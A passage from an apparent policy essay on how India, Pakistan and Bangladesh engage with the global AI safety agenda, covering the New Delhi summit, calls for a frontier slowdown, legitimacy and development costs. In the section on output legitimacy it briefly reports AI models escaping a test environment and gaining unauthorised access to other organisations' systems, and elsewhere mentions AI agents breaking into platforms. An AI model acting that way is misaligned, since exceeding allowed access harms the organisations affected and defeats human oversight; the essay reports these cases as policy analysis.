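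A stronger text might have lost the support of the United States. According to Time, the White House official Michael Kratsios said in Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." India was therefore not the only reason safety disappeared. References to safety had already fallen by more than half between the Seoul and Paris summits, and both Britain and the United States had dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names before India took over as host.

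### Objections to the summit

In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded India's Internet Freedom Foundation, reviewed the 793 public events on the summit's programme. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and companies and industry associations another 35%, which leaves about 200 for everyone else. Company heads had a roundtable and a plenary with political leaders, but trade unionists and human rights defenders had nothing comparable. Gupta published this the day before the summit opened, so it describes who set the agenda but not what people said there.

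Sinha (2026) argued in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* that the summit completed the shift from safety and regulation to innovation that had begun in Paris. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) called the involvement of civil society and affected communities "woefully absent". The Institute for Human Rights and Business reported in *India AI Summit* (2026) that job losses and biased welfare systems received little or no attention in the sessions.

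The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns on AI safety, was milder. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) quotes him calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential". He wanted countries to build binding law on them. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the summit created no means of enforcement.

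### Reactions to the calls for a slowdown

The calls to slow frontier AI reached India in September 2026, as New Delhi was hosting the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, published in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, Mithun MK (2026) complains that the leaders' declaration treated safety as one item on a list and proposed no restraint on frontier development. MK wants India to open talks with the United States and China on a temporary pause. Under MK's proposal, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, and governments would agree in advance which AI abilities trigger more testing or a halt.

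Ravi Kumar S took the other side in Time magazine, in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026). He runs Cognizant, an American IT services company with most of its staff in India. Companies like his earn money by installing AI for clients, so he has a commercial interest in faster progress, though his workers could also lose their jobs to AI.

Several Indian writers took the danger of AI seriously without trusting the people warning about it. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) suggests that the heads of AI companies may back a slowdown for selfish reasons, but adds that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), named after the Indian principle of non-violence, insists that India cannot be "a bystander to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Down To Earth magazine's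 *The AI Slowdown debate is back* (2026) explains the debate through recent cases in which AI agents broke into online platforms. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urges the government to shape AI safety to suit emerging economies.

Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) were less interested in a slowdown. They said India is not building the most advanced AI, so spreading AI and managing its consequences are more urgent there. Amitabh Kant, who represented India in G20 negotiations and once ran the government's think tank, had argued similarly in July. In Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race*, he says India should use AI for health, education and cities without trying to build the biggest models. Someone who agrees with Kant could still support a slowdown, since India would not be the one slowing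 down.

MK wrote in mid-September that the government had not argued publicly that some technical progress may need to slow. The debate in the press is still a form of uptake, because Indian editors now publish articles on extinction and the pace of AI progress. But these articles are in English, which few Indians read, and they are no evidence of what people in Pakistan or Bangladesh think.

India's government will soon have to decide whether to support Britain's proposed Manchester Compact on AI. The British prime minister's office announced the compact on 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. India could easily accept the principle of human control, because its own guidelines already contain it. Independent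 checks would be harder to accept, since India's safety institute can't require companies to let it test their systems. Pakistan and Bangladesh aren't G20 members, so they would need an invitation to help draft the text.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons for accepting a rule. Input legitimacy comes from having a say in the rule, and output legitimacy comes from the rule solving people's problems. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is open, accountable and competent, and whether the people running it are willing to listen. Schmidt argued that a good process can't make up for a lack of say or for poor results, but a bad one can discredit both.

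Both writers had in mind the European Union, which has a parliament and courts. The AI safety agenda has neither, so it is likely to do worse on the same tests. The tests are still useful because they separate complaints that need different remedies.

The agenda's input legitimacy was poor at first but has improved. Britain chose which countries to invite to the Bletchley summit, and that guest list still determines who sits on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. The New Delhi summit had over 60 more signatories than Bletchley, and every country has a vote in the UN General Assembly, which appoints the UN's scientific panel on AI. Pakistan and Bangladesh, which had no formal say at Bletchley, therefore have one at the UN.

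A government's vote gives its citizens a say only if they can influence the government. None of the three governments appears to have asked its public about severe risk before taking a position on it. A woman in rural Sylhet has probably never heard of the New Delhi declaration, which her government signed.

Throughput legitimacy, meaning how fair and open the process is, varies a great deal between the parts of the agenda. The UN panel does fairly well. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to United Nations in India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. The Secretary-General then proposed 40 names to the General Assembly, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes. The members' names and terms of office are public.

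The New Delhi summit does worse. EU officials circulated a revised text of its declaration, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February, six days before the summit opened. That text differs from the final version only in the list of signatories and small corrections, such as "to foster" for "to fostering". Diplomats usually settle such texts in advance, but this means that nothing said at the 793 public events changed the substance of the declaration, which praises "multistakeholder engagement".

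Alanoca and Okolo note that the summit also coincided with Chinese New Year and with the start of Ramadan, which made it harder for many Muslims to attend, including those of the host country. But it was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026) also credits it with new ways for civil society groups to take part, but concludes that they still had little influence on agendas and outcomes. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) warned these groups before the summit that such meetings are "not a level playing field".

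An open process does not guarantee a strong result. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, an opinion piece in Deccan Herald, calls the Bletchley summit exclusive but says it came closer than any other summit to concrete government commitments with requirements for companies.

Output legitimacy is the hardest to judge, because people don't see the disasters that were prevented. If a British institute finds that a new model helps people to make a virus, and the company fixes it, a family in Karachi is safer without hearing about it. Recent accidents suggest that the agenda addresses a real problem. MK describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and got into another company's systems. Anthropic then went through 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is only about one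 run in 47,000, but it is still a concern because companies run their models millions of times.

The agenda has done little about the worries that people in the region voice most. It has not prevented voice-cloning scams or paid to retrain call-centre workers. Companies have promised to publish data on how people use AI, which could help governments see which jobs are changing. They have also promised to test in more languages, which could make chatbots safer for people who speak only Urdu or Bengali. Both promises are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for breaking them.

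### The case that the agenda serves rich countries

Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India argue that the global debate on AI centres on large language models, the companies that build them and the race between them. They call this an important conversation "but not the most relevant for the Global South". Singh also warns that rules can entrench the existing concentration of technology. For example, if a licence for a powerful model requires tests that only Google or OpenAI can afford, the safety rule also protects those companies from a competitor in Bengaluru.

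Amlan Mohanty makes a related point in his comparison of five South Asian governments for CeRAI, the research centre that Ravindran heads. Rich countries mostly discuss how to regulate AI and reduce its risks, while the governments he studied care more about spreading AI and building the capacity to use it than about containing it. On this view, their priorities reflect a shortage of doctors, teachers and judges that cautious rich countries do not have, rather than a failure to understand the danger.

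Gupta also describes harms that are already happening. He lists people who could be jailed before trial or lose their food rations because of faulty AI in policing and welfare. He is criticizing India's government, not the safety agenda, but his examples show what officials can neglect while they host summits. A widow whose ration card stops working because software flagged her as a duplicate has a strong claim to priority over a hypothetical disaster.

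The New Delhi declaration counts against this position. If severe risk had been crowding out present harms, taking it off the agenda should have made room for them. Yet the declaration doesn't mention wrongful arrests, lost rations or fraud, even though neglect of these harms was one of the critics' main complaints. The evidence better fits the explanation that governments and companies that want investment prefer not to talk about either kind of harm.

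The argument about entrenchment is stronger, but limiting the rules to the most capable models would avoid much of the problem. Unequal influence is a reason to give Pakistan and Bangladesh seats, because leaving AI safety to others would give the richest countries even more control over it.

### The case for a wider agenda

A second group of writers accepts that frontier AI is dangerous but wants to change who handles the danger and what else gets attention. MK, the clearest example, thinks governments should not base policy on one researcher's worst-case forecast, but should not wait for the worst case either, because failures keep happening. He wants restraint together with public computing power and systems in local languages. Otherwise, he writes, a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

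Tejas Bharadwaj of Carnegie India proposes an international body that would audit AI models independently, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He suggests that Switzerland, which hosts the next summit in Geneva in 2027, start discussions on it. Only large companies and a few governments can afford such tests. With a shared laboratory, Bangladesh could find out how a model behaves in Bengali without building its own institute.

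Mohanty recommends regional cooperation, including an academy to train developers in AI safety and joint positions at the UN. The forums he suggests, BIMSTEC and SASEC, include India and Bangladesh but not Pakistan, which his study also omits. Agreement is easier without Pakistan, but it is the country with which India most needs to discuss AI's role in a military crisis.

A wider agenda dilutes the resulting agreement, because each new subject brings in more governments with something to protect, and negotiators weaken the wording until everyone can sign. The obvious example is the New Delhi declaration, which had more signatories than any earlier summit's and did not mention risk. By contrast, only ten countries backed the Seoul leaders' declaration, which refers to safety almost as often as Bletchley's.

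Separate agreements could avoid much of this. Governments could negotiate a short text on the most capable models, open to every country, and another on fraud, which police and telecom regulators would mostly carry out. India could insist on progress in the fraud talks before signing the other text. The same staff could work on both, because people who can test whether a model will help with a weapon can also test whether it will write a script for a "digital arrest".

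### The case for telling people about severe risk

A global catastrophe caused by AI would also harm people who had never used it. If it spared no country, about a quarter of the victims would be Indians, Pakistanis and Bangladeshis. They would have had almost no part in the decisions that led to it, and would probably have the weakest hospitals to deal with it. Samrat X and Sharma's warning against dismissing the danger and Business Standard's column against being a bystander both suggest that the region has a stake in preventing such a disaster. Russell, from outside the region, says that countries need binding rules "to protect their peoples".

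On this view, low concern in opinion polls is no reason to stop discussing loss of control of AI. Few people in the region seem to raise the risk themselves, and many have probably never heard the argument that it could happen, so their silence doesn't show that they accept the risk or have chosen to ignore it.

The argument is weaker for AI than for high blood pressure. Doctors could prove that high blood pressure kills people, but researchers still disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, and past data cannot settle the question. An official who tells villagers that AI may end humanity, without mentioning the experts who doubt it, is campaigning rather than informing them. People could also reasonably object that foreigners who never asked for their opinion on anything else now want their support.

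To meet this objection, governments would have to let people hear both sides and reach their own conclusion, even an unwelcome one. Deccan Herald's piece describes a small example, a People's Panel of 11 members of the public who followed key events around the Bletchley summit and gave recommendations. A South Asian version could bring together a few hundred people chosen by lot, including some who are offline, and work in Hindi, Urdu and Bengali. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown would each present their case. The government would promise in advance to answer the recommendations in parliament. If the members learned about severe risk and still put jobs first, their ranking would deserve far more weight than any existing poll.

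### Would a slowdown cost development?

The worry that slower progress would keep poor countries poor applies to all three positions. How much those countries would lose depends on what slows down. Under Dario Amodei's plan, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. People would keep the models they already have. A farmer in Punjab could still use an app that recognises wheat disease, and a clinic in Khulna could still use one that reads X-rays. Much of the gain for South Asia over the next few years will come from such uses.

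A delay would still cost something, because today's most capable model becomes the cheap one on a phone a year or two later. As an illustration, suppose that a new generation of models would raise India's output by 1%, and that India's economy is worth about $4 trillion a year:

- Yearly gain: 1% × $4 trillion = $40 billion
- Cost of a 90-day delay: $40 billion × 90 ÷ 365 = about $10 billion, or $7 per person

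The delay's $10 billion cost is roughly eight times the original budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Suppose the delay reduces the chance of a disaster that would cost India one year's output, or $4 trillion. The delay is then worth its cost if it lowers that chance by more than 0.25 percentage points ($10 billion ÷ $4 trillion). If the disaster would also kill people, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

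The 1% is a guess, and a larger gain would raise the cost in proportion. Repeated delays would also add up. If four generations of models each waited 90 days, the last would arrive almost a year late. But the calculation leaves out a benefit of a slower pace, which would give call-centre agents, programmers and clerks, whose jobs are most exposed, more time to retrain.

The bigger danger for South Asia may be how other countries would enforce a slowdown. To check that nobody is secretly training a more capable model, governments might track or ration advanced chips. India wants 100,000 specialised processors by the end of 2026, mostly for researchers and companies that are far from building the most capable models. A badly designed agreement could subject them to the same chip controls as OpenAI. In return for its support, India could ask for an exemption below a certain amount of computing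 power and for access to shared testing. It has bargaining power because the companies that want a slowdown also want Indian customers. Pakistan and Bangladesh have much less, and would depend on India or China to make the same demands for them.
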